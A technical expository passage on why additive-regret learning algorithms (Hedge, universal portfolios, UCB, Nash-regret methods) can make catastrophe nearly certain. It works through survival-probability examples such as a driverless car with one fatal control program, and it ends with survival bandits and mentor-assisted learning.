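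The best policy under a cap may involve chance. If the cap for the truck is one in 20,000, the pass is too dangerous and the valley road is safer than necessary. Choosing the pass at random for a third of the trips meets the cap exactly and raises average earnings from $700 to $800. Schmid and colleagues prove more generally that the best policy under a cap can be a random choice, made once at the start, between two deterministic policies.

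They also warn that policies that cap the probability of catastrophe can behave in "controversial" ways when every safe action greatly reduces performance. For example, a controller might be able to do a task safely and with good performance in 99 cases out of 100. In the remaining case, it loses a lot of performance if it avoids catastrophe and none if it lets the catastrophe happen. With a cap of 1%, the policy with the best performance lets the catastrophe happen every time that case arises. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) compares these policies with an alternative that gives up some overall performance, and argues that the alternative trades safety for performance more as people would expect. A designer can also cap the risk in each situation separately, which rules out policies that make catastrophe certain in rare cases.

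### Where the probabilities come from

All these methods assume that the risks are already known. Roy's rule requires the mean and standard deviation of every portfolio, and the backward recursion requires the probability of every next state after every action. Abate and colleagues could supply these probabilities for the two rooms because they had specified the heat losses, the random disturbances and the reliability of the switch themselves.

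An error in the estimated death rate can reverse the decision. With three months left, operating on the ill patient is best only if the operation kills fewer than about 26% of patients. If the true death rate is 30%, the patient's chance of survival is 68.6% with an immediate operation and 72.9% with waiting. But even at that rate, a series of 20 operations would have three deaths or fewer about 11% of the time, and a doctor who saw three deaths in 20 would estimate the risk at 15%. More operations would give a better estimate, but more patients would die.

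Geibel and Wysotzki's method does not need the probabilities in advance, but it has to estimate them from repeated runs, restarting the system after each failure. They tested each learned policy in 1,000 further runs on the simulated tank, where failures do no harm. A policy with a 10% risk would break the limits in about 100 of those runs.

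## Additive regret becomes the standard, and why its algorithms fail to survive, 1957 to 2021

A learner that does not know the risks in advance has to discover them while it acts. From the 1950s onward, statisticians and later computer scientists found methods for doing this with strong guarantees, but nearly all the guarantees concern a sum or average of payoffs. When the payoffs are survival probabilities, an algorithm can meet such a guarantee and still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

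### From army weather forecasts to Hedge

James Hannan forecast the weather for the US Army Air Force during the Second World War. He recalled in *A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010) that one method was to search old records for days like the current one and predict whatever had usually come next. In 1957, by then a statistician at Michigan State University, he published a strategy for repeatedly playing a game against an opponent whose moves follow no known pattern. At each stage, the player uses a smoothed version of the best reply to the opponent's past moves. Hannan measured success by the player's average regret against the best fixed action. Researchers now call a strategy "Hannan consistent" if this average is at most zero in the long run.

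Few people noticed the result at the time. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi suggest that Hannan's cryptic writing was one reason, and they say computer scientists rediscovered the result in the 1990s.

Herbert Robbins, under whom Hannan had begun his research, worked on the bandit problem, in which a learner sees only the payoff of the action it takes. In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Robbins showed that, for a broad class of these problems, the lowest achievable regret grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. A rule that does well on every problem in the class has to retry actions that look inferior, because an unlucky start can make the best action look bad.

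Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, begin with a gambler who keeps losing at the races and lets his friends bet for him. He stakes the same amount on every race and divides it among the friends according to how well each has done. He hopes to finish the season with nearly as much as if he had staked everything with the luckiest friend. Freund and Schapire's algorithm, Hedge, achieves this for any list of strategies, usually called experts. Hartline uses "Hedge" and "exponential weights" for the same algorithm.

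Suppose that there are N experts and that each expert's loss in a round lies between 0 and 1. Hedge gives every expert a starting weight of 1/N and then repeats three steps:

1. Follow one expert, chosen at random with probability proportional to its weight.
2. Observe the losses of all the experts, including those it did not follow.
3. Multiply each expert's weight by exp(−η × its loss), where η is a positive number called the learning rate.

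Freund and Schapire's gambler divides his stake among his friends, which gives the same expected loss as choosing one friend at random. The random choice applies to actions that cannot be divided, such as a turn of a steering wheel.

The proof of the guarantee follows the sum of all the weights, which starts at 1. Let L be Hedge's total expected loss after T rounds and L* the total loss of the best expert. At the end, the sum of the weights is at least the best expert's own weight, (1/N) × exp(−ηL*). An inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding shows that a round with expected loss ℓ multiplies the sum by at most exp(−ηℓ + η²/8), so at the end the sum is at most exp(−ηL + η²T/8). Putting the two bounds together and taking logarithms gives

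L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

A low learning rate makes the first term large because Hedge is slow to shift weight away from bad experts, while a high one makes the second term large because a few bad rounds change the weights too much. Setting η = √(8 ln N / T) makes the two terms equal and gives a regret bound of √(T ln N / 2), the version in Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's 2006 textbook, *Prediction, Learning, and Games*. With two experts and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 59, against about 118 from Freund and Schapire's original formula. According to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018), no algorithm's worst-case regret can grow more slowly than √(T ln N).

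### The assumptions that make averaging harmless

Optimizing an average makes sense if a learner can make up for its mistakes. Liaw and Plaut (2026) observe in *Learning When Not to Learn* that nearly all of the theory assumes it can, openly or not, and that this assumption takes different forms in different settings.

In the simplest settings, bounded payoffs are enough. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, a mistake in one round adds at most 1 to the total loss, or 0.0001 to the average over 10,000 rounds. Survival probabilities also lie between 0 and 1, so Hedge's guarantee applies to them unchanged.

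Standard regret also evaluates the comparator as if the learner's past actions had not affected later losses. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives an example of how this can go wrong. The learner loses nothing in round 1, but if it chose a particular action in that round, it loses 1 point in every later round whatever it does. Otherwise it never loses any points. If the learner chooses its first action by tossing a coin, it has a 50% chance of losing 9,999 points over 10,000 rounds.

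Standard regret is nevertheless zero in every run. It compares the player's action in each round with an alternative action in that round, after the same history, so a player who has fallen into the trap is compared only with others in the trap. Arora and colleagues propose "policy regret", which compares the player's result with the result of taking a fixed action from the beginning. In the example, policy regret averages about 5,000 points.

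They prove that no bandit algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret if losses may depend on the whole history. If losses depend only on a limited number of recent actions, an algorithm can repeat each action in batches long enough for the effects of earlier actions to wear off. For the bandit problem with k actions, this gives policy regret that grows as T to the power 2/3. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) also calls the standard measure inadequate against opponents that adapt to the learner. Its opponents likewise respond only to a limited number of recent policies, and in both cases this limited memory rules out permanent harm.

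Reinforcement learning, in which actions change the state of the world, needs a further assumption. Liaw and Plaut cite Azar and colleagues (2017) for the assumption that the environment resets at the start of each episode, and Jaksch and colleagues (2010) for the assumption that the learner can get from any state to any other. Models that satisfy the second assumption are called communicating. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) still uses them, and one of its examples has two equally good states and moves between them that earn nothing. A learner that re-examines the other state earns nothing while moving, but it can always come back. If one of the moves led to a state with no rewards and no exit, a learner that made that move once would lose everything it could have earned in the remaining rounds.

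These assumptions hold for a car in a simulator, because the programmer can restart it after a crash, but not for the same car on a public road.

### Two experts, one of them fatal

Suppose a driverless car has two control programs. One never causes a catastrophe, and the other causes one in every round the car follows it. Hedge has to choose a program in each of 10,000 rounds without being told beforehand which is safe. After each round it receives data on what both programs would have done, which is more information than a real car would have.

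An expert's loss is its per-round risk: 0 for the safe program and 1 for the fatal one. The learning rate is √(8 ln 2 / 10,000), or about 0.0235. After t − 1 rounds, Hedge has multiplied the fatal program's weight by exp(−η(t − 1)) and left the other weight unchanged. The risk in round t is therefore

r(t) = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(η(t − 1))].

The safe program never risks catastrophe, so additive regret is the sum of these risks. This sum is close to the area under the curve 1/(1 + exp(ηx)) from x = 0 onward, which is (ln 2)/η, or about 29.4. The sum exceeds this area by about half its first term, or 0.25. Additive regret is therefore about 29.7, or 0.3% of a point per round, about half of what the guarantee allows.

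The chance of surviving every round is the product of the terms 1 − r(t), because Hedge makes a fresh random choice in each round. Its negative logarithm is the sum of ln(1 + exp(−ηk)) for k from 0 to 9,999. To find the area under this curve, we can expand the logarithm as a series and integrate it term by term:

(1/η) × (1 − 1/4 + 1/9 − 1/16 + …) = π² ÷ (12η), or about 34.9.

Half of the first term adds 0.35, bringing the total to about 35.3. The overall survival probability is therefore exp(−35.3), or about 5 in 10¹⁶, roughly the chance of tossing 51 heads in a row.

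| Round | Risk in that round | Total risk so far | Chance of having survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 45% | 4.7 | 0.0016 |
| 100 | 8.9% | 25.8 | 3 in 10¹⁴ |
| 200 | 0.9% | 29.3 | 7 in 10¹⁶ |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 29.7 | 5 in 10¹⁶ |

Almost all the damage happens in the first 200 rounds. The car is nearly perfect over the other 9,800, which brings the average down to 0.3%.

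Setting Hedge's learning rate for a longer run reduces its average regret but also makes it less likely to survive. Over a million rounds, the recommended rate is ten times lower, so Hedge takes about ten times as long to abandon the fatal program. Average regret falls to about 0.03% per round, and the chance of survival to about 1 in 10¹⁵².

Making the bad program less dangerous helps little. If it carries a 1% risk in each round instead of 100%, its weight falls a hundred times more slowly, so the car follows it far more often. Over 10,000 rounds the risks add up to about 25.6, only slightly less than before, and the chance of survival is about 7 in a trillion.

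A higher learning rate helps much more. With η = 1, additive regret is about 0.96 however long the run is, and the car survives about 30% of the time. But no learning rate can raise the car's chance of survival above one half, because Hedge has no information before round 1 and, with equal starting weights, follows the fatal program in that round with probability 1/2. If only one of N programs is safe and the others are certain to cause catastrophe, the limit is 1/N.

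Freund and Schapire also allow unequal starting weights, for designers who expect some experts to do better than others. At the standard learning rate, a 99% chance of survival requires the fatal program to start with only about 1/4,300 of the total weight. A designer who could set the weights that way would already know which program to avoid. Without that knowledge, the algorithm needs a source of information other than trial and error, such as the mentor that Plaut and colleagues' modified Hedge can ask for help.

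### What a regret bound permits

Hedge survives poorly because of how it makes its choices. Its regret bound alone does not imply poor survival, since a learner that takes no risk at all also satisfies the bound.

If the comparator never risks catastrophe, regret equals total risk. A regret of √T in every run then means a survival probability of at most exp(−√T), which is about 4 in 10⁴⁴ for 10,000 rounds. Even a regret of ln T, which is excellent by additive standards, means a survival probability of at most 1/T, or one in 10,000 over the same number of rounds.

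However, most guarantees for randomized algorithms limit only the expected regret, averaged over runs. Suppose an agent chooses its policy at random before the first of T rounds. With probability 1/√T it picks a policy that fails in every round, and otherwise it picks one that never fails. Its expected regret is T × 1/√T = √T, yet it survives with probability 1 − 1/√T. Over 10,000 rounds, its expected regret is 100 and its chance of survival is 99%. Additive regret includes all 10,000 failures in a bad run, although only the first affects survival.

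The car could keep Hedge's probabilities in every round and still have a much better chance of survival. Suppose it draws one random number between 0 and 1 at the start, and follows the fatal program in any round where Hedge's probability of doing so is above that number. The probability in each round is unchanged, so the expected additive regret is still 29.7. That probability is highest in round 1, at 50%, so a car whose number is above 0.5 never follows the fatal program. Its chance of survival is one half, compared with 5 in 10¹⁶ if it makes a fresh random choice in every round.

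An expected regret of 29.7 is therefore consistent with both figures. A learner's chance of survival depends on how its risks in different rounds are related, which expected regret does not measure.

### When repeated exploration makes failure certain

Catastrophe becomes certain if a learner keeps taking new risks whose total grows without limit. Suppose that in round t a learner tries a risky action with probability 1/√t and otherwise acts safely, and that each try has a 1% chance of causing catastrophe, whatever happened before. The learner tries the action less and less often, and by round 10,000 it does so only about once in a hundred rounds.

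The sum 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√T is close to 2√T, so the total risk is close to 0.02 × √T. The total divided by T goes to zero, so the learner has sublinear additive regret. But the total grows without limit, so the chance of survival, which is at most exp(−total risk), goes to zero.

| Rounds | Average regret per round | Total risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19% | 0.19 | 83% |
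| 10,000 | 0.020% | 1.99 | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0020% | 19.99 | 2 in a billion |

If the risk of each try were one in a million instead of 1%, the total risk would still grow without limit, but the learner's chance of survival would take about 120 billion rounds to fall to one half.

The rate of exploration matters more. If the learner tries the action with probability 1/t, the total risk grows logarithmically with T, so the chance of survival still goes to zero. But with a 1% risk per try, it is 87% after a million rounds and does not fall to one half until about 10³⁰ rounds. With probability 1/t² and the same risk per try, the total risk never exceeds about 0.0164, and the learner has about a 98% chance of surviving forever. However, it tries the action fewer than two times on average, which is usually too few to learn whether the action is good.

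Lai and Robbins showed that, in the bandit problems they studied, a rule with low additive regret across the whole class must try each inferior action a number of times that grows with the logarithm of T. If each try of one such action carries a fixed risk of catastrophe, the probability of survival goes to zero as T grows.

### Agents that have to try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020; journal version 2021) extended the argument to a very wide class of environments, those whose probabilities a computer could calculate to any desired accuracy. The environment may contain traps, and it never restarts. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and rewards in the distant future count for less.

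An agent in this setting is "strongly asymptotically optimal" if, in every such environment, its expected future reward converges with probability 1 to the best achievable from its current position. The weak version requires only that the average shortfall go to zero. An agent stuck in a trap may count as optimal under either definition, because little reward is achievable from there. Cohen and colleagues point out that sublinear regret is a much stronger requirement, because it compares the agent's reward with what was achievable from the beginning.

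The main theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever (the No Heaven Assumption). Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to it. An event is accessible if the agent keeps meeting recognizable situations in which some plan of fixed length would bring it about with at least some fixed probability. When the event is the agent's own destruction, the theorem implies that the agent will eventually be either destroyed or unable to destroy itself.

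The first step of the proof is to show that the agent must carry out every plan infinitely often, as long as the opportunities keep coming. Suppose it stopped carrying out some plan after n tries. Another environment could behave exactly like the true one until the agent has tried the plan n + 1 times, and then pay the maximum reward forever. The agent could not tell the two environments apart from its experience, so it would behave the same way in both. In the second environment it would keep passing up the maximum reward, which contradicts the assumption that it is asymptotically optimal in every environment. If some plan destroys the agent with probability at least ε on each try, the chance of surviving n separate tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows.

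Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it has lost the ability to destroy itself. They concede that the word does not suit a chess program, which never had that ability and does not need it. But they argue that a person or an autopilot that lost all access to dangerous actions would lose most other abilities too. They prove a slightly weaker result for weak asymptotic optimality, in which opportunities for destruction may continue but cannot keep occurring in a fixed share of rounds.

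The theorem does not establish whether an agent is likely to fail within ten years or a billion. It also depends on requiring good performance in every computable environment, however far-fetched. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested the idea, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great opportunity. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to resolve such a question.

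An agent that gives up the guarantee can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues show this with a Bayesian agent, which assigns probabilities to possible environments and updates them as it learns. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing at first but may start to give 1 at some unknown time, and the agent assigns a probability of one half to this never happening. Trying the second action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875, so some early exploration is worthwhile. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, another try is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent should stay with the first action. It may miss a better reward, but in a dangerous environment a similar calculation could lead an agent to stop taking risks.

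Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. It is more likely to defer when it expects to learn a lot from the mentor's actions. Its expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it defers goes to zero. The mentor need not be an expert at the task, but the guarantee covers only reward, so the designer still has to trust the mentor not to cause a catastrophe while exploring.

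## Learning to maximize a product of wealth or rewards, 1991 to 2023

Hedge is designed to keep the sum of losses low, so its poor chance of survival may not seem surprising. Other learning algorithms are designed to make a product high. Most of them come from finance, where gains and losses compound. For example, an investor who gains 10% one year and loses 10% the next ends up with 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of the original money. These algorithms have strong guarantees, but the guarantees allow losses that a growing fortune can make up for. A survival probability can't recover from such losses because it never increases.

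### Kelly's gambler

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives the results of baseball games over a private wire while bets are still open. The teams are evenly matched and the bets pay even money. The wire is noisy, so each tip is right with probability q and wrong with probability p = 1 − q.

To maximize expected capital, a gambler stakes everything on every game. If each tip has a 60% chance of being right, the expected capital after 100 bets is about 83 million times the original sum. But that average comes entirely from the one run in about 10²² in which all 100 tips are right, and in every other run the gambler goes broke.

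Kelly's gambler stakes a fixed fraction f of current capital each time. After W wins and L losses, the original capital has grown by a factor of

(1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L.

The logarithm of this product is a sum, so the law of large numbers applies to it. Over many bets, the average growth per bet approaches q × ln(1 + f) + p × ln(1 − f), which is highest when f = q − p. If 60% of tips are right, the best stake is 20% of current wealth.

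| Stake | Growth factor after 60 wins and 40 losses | Expected growth factor after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 20% | 7.5 | 50.5 |
| 50% | 0.033 | 13,781 |
| 100% | 0 | 83 million |

A gambler who stakes half the capital each time typically loses about 97% of it, although every bet is favorable. As the fraction staked, f, approaches 1, the logarithm of 1 − f falls without limit, so no gain can justify staking everything on a bet that might lose. Kelly's gambler stakes everything only if the wire transmits without error.

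Kelly stressed that the logarithm appears because the gambler reinvests his winnings, not because of how he values money. If his wife let him bet one dollar a week without reinvesting, his winnings would add up instead of multiplying, and he should maximize the expected value of each bet.

The economist Paul Samuelson objected that the fastest growth is not necessarily best for a particular person. Economists describe attitudes to risk with a utility function and assume that a rational investor maximizes its expected value. Suppose someone's utility is −1 divided by their final capital, so losses hurt much more than equal gains help. At Kelly's 20% stake, each bet multiplies the expected value of 1/capital by 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8, which is exactly 1. This person therefore gets the same expected utility from a thousand of Kelly's bets as from never betting. Their best stake is about 10%, however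 long the game lasts. *Universal Portfolios* (Cover, 1996; first published in 1991) calls Samuelson's work on the subject a "spirited defense of utility theory".

The reply is already in Kelly's paper, where Kelly does not claim to maximize anyone's utility. In a game that never ends, Kelly's gambler will, with probability 1, eventually pull permanently ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction. Kelly conceded that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler weighs being broke against having a fortune.

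Samuelson's objection is weaker when the product is a survival probability. If all that matters is whether a catastrophe happens, the expected product is the expected utility, and no logarithm is needed. Taking logarithms can rank learners wrongly when the product varies from run to run. A learner with a survival probability of 0.9 in half its runs and 0.1 in the other half survives 50% of the time. A learner with a survival probability of 0.4 in every run survives 40% of the time but has the higher expected logarithm.

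### Cover's universal portfolios

Kelly's gambler knows how reliable the wire is. Thomas Cover, an information theorist at Stanford, wanted a method for investors who know nothing about the market and will not assume it follows any statistical pattern.

His comparator is the best "constant rebalanced portfolio" in hindsight, which keeps a fixed share of its money in each asset by trading every day. Rebalancing can produce growth that no single asset provides. Suppose a stock alternately doubles and halves each day, while cash keeps its value. Neither grows over two days, but a portfolio rebalanced to hold half its money in each grows by a factor of 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125.

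With two assets, Cover's method amounts to hiring one manager for every possible split b between 0 and 1. Each manager receives the same tiny sum and rebalances to that split every day. The investor never moves money between managers, and pools their money at the end. The final wealth is therefore the average of the managers' results, and a manager who does well automatically controls more of the money as time passes. A real investor can get the same result alone. If S(b) is the growth so far of the portfolio with split b, the share to put in the first asset today is

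∫ b × S(b) db ÷ ∫ S(b) db, with both integrals from 0 to 1.

Cover and Ordentlich, in *Universal Portfolios with Side Information*, proved a guarantee for this method that holds in every market. With two assets and T days, the investor ends with at least 1/(T + 1) of the best rebalanced portfolio's wealth, so the regret in log wealth is at most ln(T + 1). Hannan's older approach to repeated games does not give this result directly, because it assumes bounded losses, and the logarithmic loss grows without limit as a day's return approaches zero.

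The proof begins by multiplying out the daily returns, which turns any rebalanced portfolio's wealth into a sum over all the ways of picking one asset per day. A sequence that picks the first asset on k of the T days contributes b^k × (1 − b)^(T − k) times the return from putting everything into the picked asset each day. These returns are the same for the best portfolio and the universal portfolio, and only their coefficients differ, so the ratio of the best portfolio's wealth to the universal portfolio's is at most the largest ratio between matching coefficients.

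The best portfolio's coefficient is at most (k/T)^k × (1 − k/T)^(T − k). The universal portfolio's coefficient is the average of b^k × (1 − b)^(T − k) over all b, which equals 1 ÷ [(T + 1) × C(T, k)], where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of T. The ratio of the two is at most

(T + 1) × C(T, k) × (k/T)^k × (1 − k/T)^(T − k).

Everything after T + 1 is the probability that a coin with a k/T chance of heads lands heads exactly k times in T tosses. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the ratio is at most T + 1.

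Cover and Ordentlich also show that giving more of the initial money to managers with extreme splits improves the guaranteed share to 1/(2√(T + 1)).

Losing a factor of T + 1 matters little over a long period if the comparator grows exponentially. At 0.2% a day, the best rebalanced portfolio would turn $1 into about $476 million over 10,000 days, and the guarantee would leave the investor with at least about $47,600. The investor's growth rate would be at most about 0.09 percentage points a day lower than the best portfolio's, and this gap approaches zero as the period gets longer.

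### The guarantee applied to survival

The same mathematics applies to the driverless car with one safe and one fatal control program. The programs correspond to the assets, and their per-round survival probabilities of 1 and 0 correspond to the returns. The car chooses a program at random again in each round, and the split b becomes the probability that it chooses the safe one.

The best fixed split always follows the safe program and has a product of 1. The universal portfolio follows it with probability 1/2 in round 1, 2/3 in round 2, 3/4 in round 3 and so on. The product is

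1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1),

so the car does exactly as well as the guarantee requires and no better. Over 10,000 rounds, its chance of survival is about 0.0001. The investor could pay for learning out of exponential growth, but the comparator's product here can never exceed 1.

| Method | Chance of surviving 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|
| Hedge with the standard learning rate | 5 in 10¹⁶ |
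| Universal portfolio, equal sums for all splits | 0.0001 |
| Universal portfolio, more money for extreme splits | 0.0056 |
| Half the money for each program, with no rebalancing | 0.5 |

The last row uses a simpler scheme that Cover and Ordentlich describe for combining N experts, which gives each expert 1/N of the money and never moves money between them. The total is then at least 1/N of what the best expert would have earned with all the money. In the car, the fatal program loses its whole share in round 1, so the car follows the safe program in every later round. The universal portfolio does worse because it also has to compete with every mixture of the two programs, and it keeps some money with managers who still use the fatal one.

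Multiplying payoffs therefore raises the car's chance of survival from 5 in 10¹⁶ to one half, but the chance can't go higher without advance knowledge of which program is safe. The total logarithmic regret is ln 2 however long the run is, so the average regret approaches zero as the run gets longer.

A realistic car also has to choose different actions for different inputs. Cover and Ordentlich allow for this with "side information", a signal that arrives before each decision, and run a separate universal portfolio for each value of the signal. Suppose the car meets each of ten kinds of road 1,000 times and has to learn separately which program is safe on each. With equal initial sums for all splits, its chance of survival is (1/1,001)¹⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰.

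Even these figures depend on feedback on both programs after every round. Plaut and colleagues note that earlier work on products has regret bounds that grow with T even though it assumes such feedback.

### Nash regret and the geometric mean

Researchers interested in fairness later applied products to the bandit problem, where feedback is more limited. In *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022) consider a clinical trial that gives each new patient one of k drugs. The average benefit can be high even if the doctors test drugs carelessly on the first patients. Barman and colleagues therefore use the geometric mean of the patients' expected benefits, which economists call Nash social welfare. It rises when some benefit moves from a well-off patient to a badly off one, unless too much is lost in the transfer.

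Bandit researchers call the available actions "arms". Let μ* be the highest mean reward of any arm, with all rewards between 0 and 1. Let m(t) be the mean reward of the arm that the learner chooses in round t, averaged over runs. Then

Nash regret = μ* − [m(1) × m(2) × … × m(T)]^(1/T).

The standard upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm can do very badly by this measure. UCB adds an allowance for uncertainty to each arm's average reward and chooses the arm with the highest total. The allowance is large for rarely tried arms, so UCB keeps returning to them. Barman and colleagues give an example with two arms, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one whose mean reward is almost zero, at (2e)^(−T), where T is the number of rounds. UCB almost certainly chooses the bad arm at least ln T times, or about nine times in 10,000 rounds. Those few rounds hardly affect the arithmetic mean, but they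 bring the geometric mean close to zero.

Taking logarithms and using a standard algorithm for sums does not solve the problem either. The logarithm of a reward near zero can be arbitrarily large and negative, and an additive guarantee on logarithms gives only a multiplicative guarantee on the rewards.

Barman and colleagues' own algorithm has two phases. It first chooses arms at random for a number of rounds roughly proportional to √(T log T). It then always chooses the arm with the highest value of

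average reward + 4 × √(average reward × ln T ÷ number of times chosen).

This algorithm's allowance is smaller for arms with a low average reward, whereas UCB's does not depend on the average. As a result, with high probability the algorithm never chooses a very poor arm in the second phase. A refined version ends the first phase as soon as one arm's total reward is large enough, and its Nash regret is at most proportional to √(k log T / T).

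This is close to the best possible rate. The geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, so Nash regret is at least as large as ordinary average regret, whose worst case cannot shrink faster than √(k/T). But the constants are large. For two arms, the explicit bound for the first version of the algorithm is above 1 at 10,000 rounds, so it guarantees nothing, and falls to about 0.02 at 100 million rounds.

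If rewards are survival probabilities, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over T rounds is their geometric mean raised to the power T. Even a geometric mean of 0.99 gives only about a 2 in 10⁴⁴ chance of surviving 10,000 rounds. A 99% chance of surviving that many rounds requires a geometric mean of about 0.999999.

The first phase of the algorithm has the same problem. With one safe arm, one fatal arm and 100 million rounds, random exploration lasts about a million rounds, each with a survival probability of one half. Those rounds lower the geometric mean by less than 1%, but surviving them all is as likely as tossing a million heads in a row. In Plaut and colleagues' terms, the Nash regret bound makes the average chance of catastrophe go to zero, but not the total.

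### Successors to Nash regret

Ghosh (2026), in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, objects that Nash regret averages over runs before it multiplies. In a clinical trial, each group of patients goes through a single, irreversible series of treatments, and a good result in some other run does not help them. Ghosh therefore takes the geometric mean within each run and averages afterwards. (Ghosh cites Kelly as a precedent but describes his rule as maximizing expected final wealth, which is the aim that sends Kelly's gambler broke.)

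With this change, choosing an arm with a mean reward of zero even once gives the whole run a score of zero. Ghosh proves that for any algorithm that might try every arm, there is a bandit problem with a perfect arm and a zero arm in which the algorithm's regret is at least the probability that it ever chooses the zero arm.

To get a positive result, Ghosh assumes that every arm's mean is above some fixed floor, which the algorithm does not need as an input. A modified algorithm, which explores the arms in turn instead of at random, then achieves the same rate as before, up to logarithmic factors. Ghosh also proves a bound that holds with high probability in a single run.

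Even with the floor, the product can still be close to zero. Suppose that a learner plays 10,000 rounds, choosing an arm with a survival probability of 0.5 per round in 100 of them and a perfectly safe arm in the rest. The geometric mean of its survival probabilities is 0.993, but its chance of surviving all 10,000 rounds is about 8 in 10³¹.

Other successors widen the range of problems. *Nash Regret Guarantees for Linear Bandits* (2023) deals with arms whose mean rewards depend linearly on known features, so trying one arm gives information about others. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) studies the best achievable rate in that setting, as well as a family of other means with different trade-offs between fairness and total benefit. Both papers still judge performance by a mean over rounds.

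### Budgets that can run out

Another branch of bandit research models ruin directly. The 2019 paper *Open Problem* introduced the survival bandit, in which a learner starts with a budget and adds each reward, positive or negative, to it. The learner must earn as much as possible while keeping the probability of ruin low. The paper left open several questions, including how to define regret for this problem.

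*Gambler Bandits and the Regret of Being Ruined* (Perotto, Vakili and colleagues, 2021) studies the case in which every reward is +1 or −1. It measures regret as the usual shortfall in reward plus the expected loss from possible ruin, and uses this measure to compare standard bandit algorithms in experiments.

The setting resembles the classic gambler's ruin problem. If a learner starts with a budget of b and uses only one arm, which wins with probability q > 1/2, it eventually goes broke with probability ((1 − q)/q)^b. The figures below are for an arm that wins 60% of the time.

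| Starting budget | Probability of eventual ruin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 1.7% |
| 20 | 0.03% |

Exploration reduces this protection. Suppose the learner starts with 10 units and first tries another arm ten times, and that arm wins only 40% of the time. On average, the learner loses 2 units. With 8 units left, its chance of eventual ruin under the good arm is 3.9%, more than double the original figure. If it avoids ruin, it can still earn the lost units back.

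In *The Survival Bandit Problem*, Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022) define the time of ruin as the first round in which the budget reaches zero or less, and the probability of survival as the chance that this never happens. They assume that at least one arm has a positive chance of survival if used forever. Without that assumption, every policy would eventually lead to ruin.

No policy can guarantee sublinear regret in every survival bandit problem. Suppose the budget is 1 and there are two arms, one that always gives a reward of +1 and one that always gives −1. A learner that does not know which is which picks the wrong arm first with probability one half, which uses up the budget and loses the rewards of all T rounds. Its expected regret is at least T/2.

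Riou and colleagues split the regret into the regret of runs that avoid ruin and the probability of ruin. They prove a lower bound on the probability of ruin and find policies that match it. They then restart such policies over periods that double in length each time. The resulting policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy can do better on one problem without doing worse on another.

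*Simple Modification of the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm by Generalized Weighted Averages* (2023) evaluates heuristic algorithms by their remaining budget and by the percentage of simulated runs that have avoided ruin by each step, which estimates the probability of surviving to that step.

In the example with a budget of 1, as in the example of the car with two control programs, the first mistake is fatal and nothing warns the learner beforehand. With a budget of 2, the learner can pick the wrong arm, lose one unit, learn from the loss and switch to the other arm without ever going broke. The extra unit raises its chance of survival from one half to certainty.

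A growing budget also makes later rounds safer. If no single loss exceeds one unit, a learner with 20 units cannot be ruined in the next 19 rounds, whatever it does. A driverless car builds no such reserve by covering 10,000 miles safely, because a fatal crash on the next mile is as irreversible as one on the first.

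## How asking a mentor for help makes the chance of catastrophe vanish, 2024 to 2025

A learner doesn't need dangerous experiments if it can ask someone who knows what is safe. Plaut and colleagues found an algorithm that asks for help in a share of rounds that goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, and whose total regret also goes to zero, provided the mentor's policy belongs to a class that ordinary methods can learn. Some such condition is necessary, because they also prove that no learner that asks so rarely can match the safety of every possible mentor.

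For example, a car's only input might be the gap to the vehicle in front, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its only actions might be braking and holding speed. The mentor brakes whenever the gap is below a fixed braking point, which isn't programmed into the car.

### Which policies the learner can learn

The VC dimension of a class of policies is the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign the two actions in every possible combination. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when some policy in the class is always right. Inputs are smoothed if each is drawn from a distribution that the adversary chooses, and that distribution makes no set of inputs more than 1/σ times as likely as a uniform distribution does.

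The car's class contains one policy for each possible braking point. Its VC dimension is 1, because no such policy holds speed at a small gap and brakes at a larger one. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can keep choosing gaps inside the range where the braking point may still lie and declare the car's action wrong each time. With smoothed inputs, the adversary cannot reliably choose gaps inside that range once it becomes very narrow.

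Plaut and colleagues' theorem covers any class with finite Littlestone dimension, and any class with finite VC dimension if the inputs are smoothed. Standard online learning achieves sublinear regret under the same conditions.

### What happens in one round

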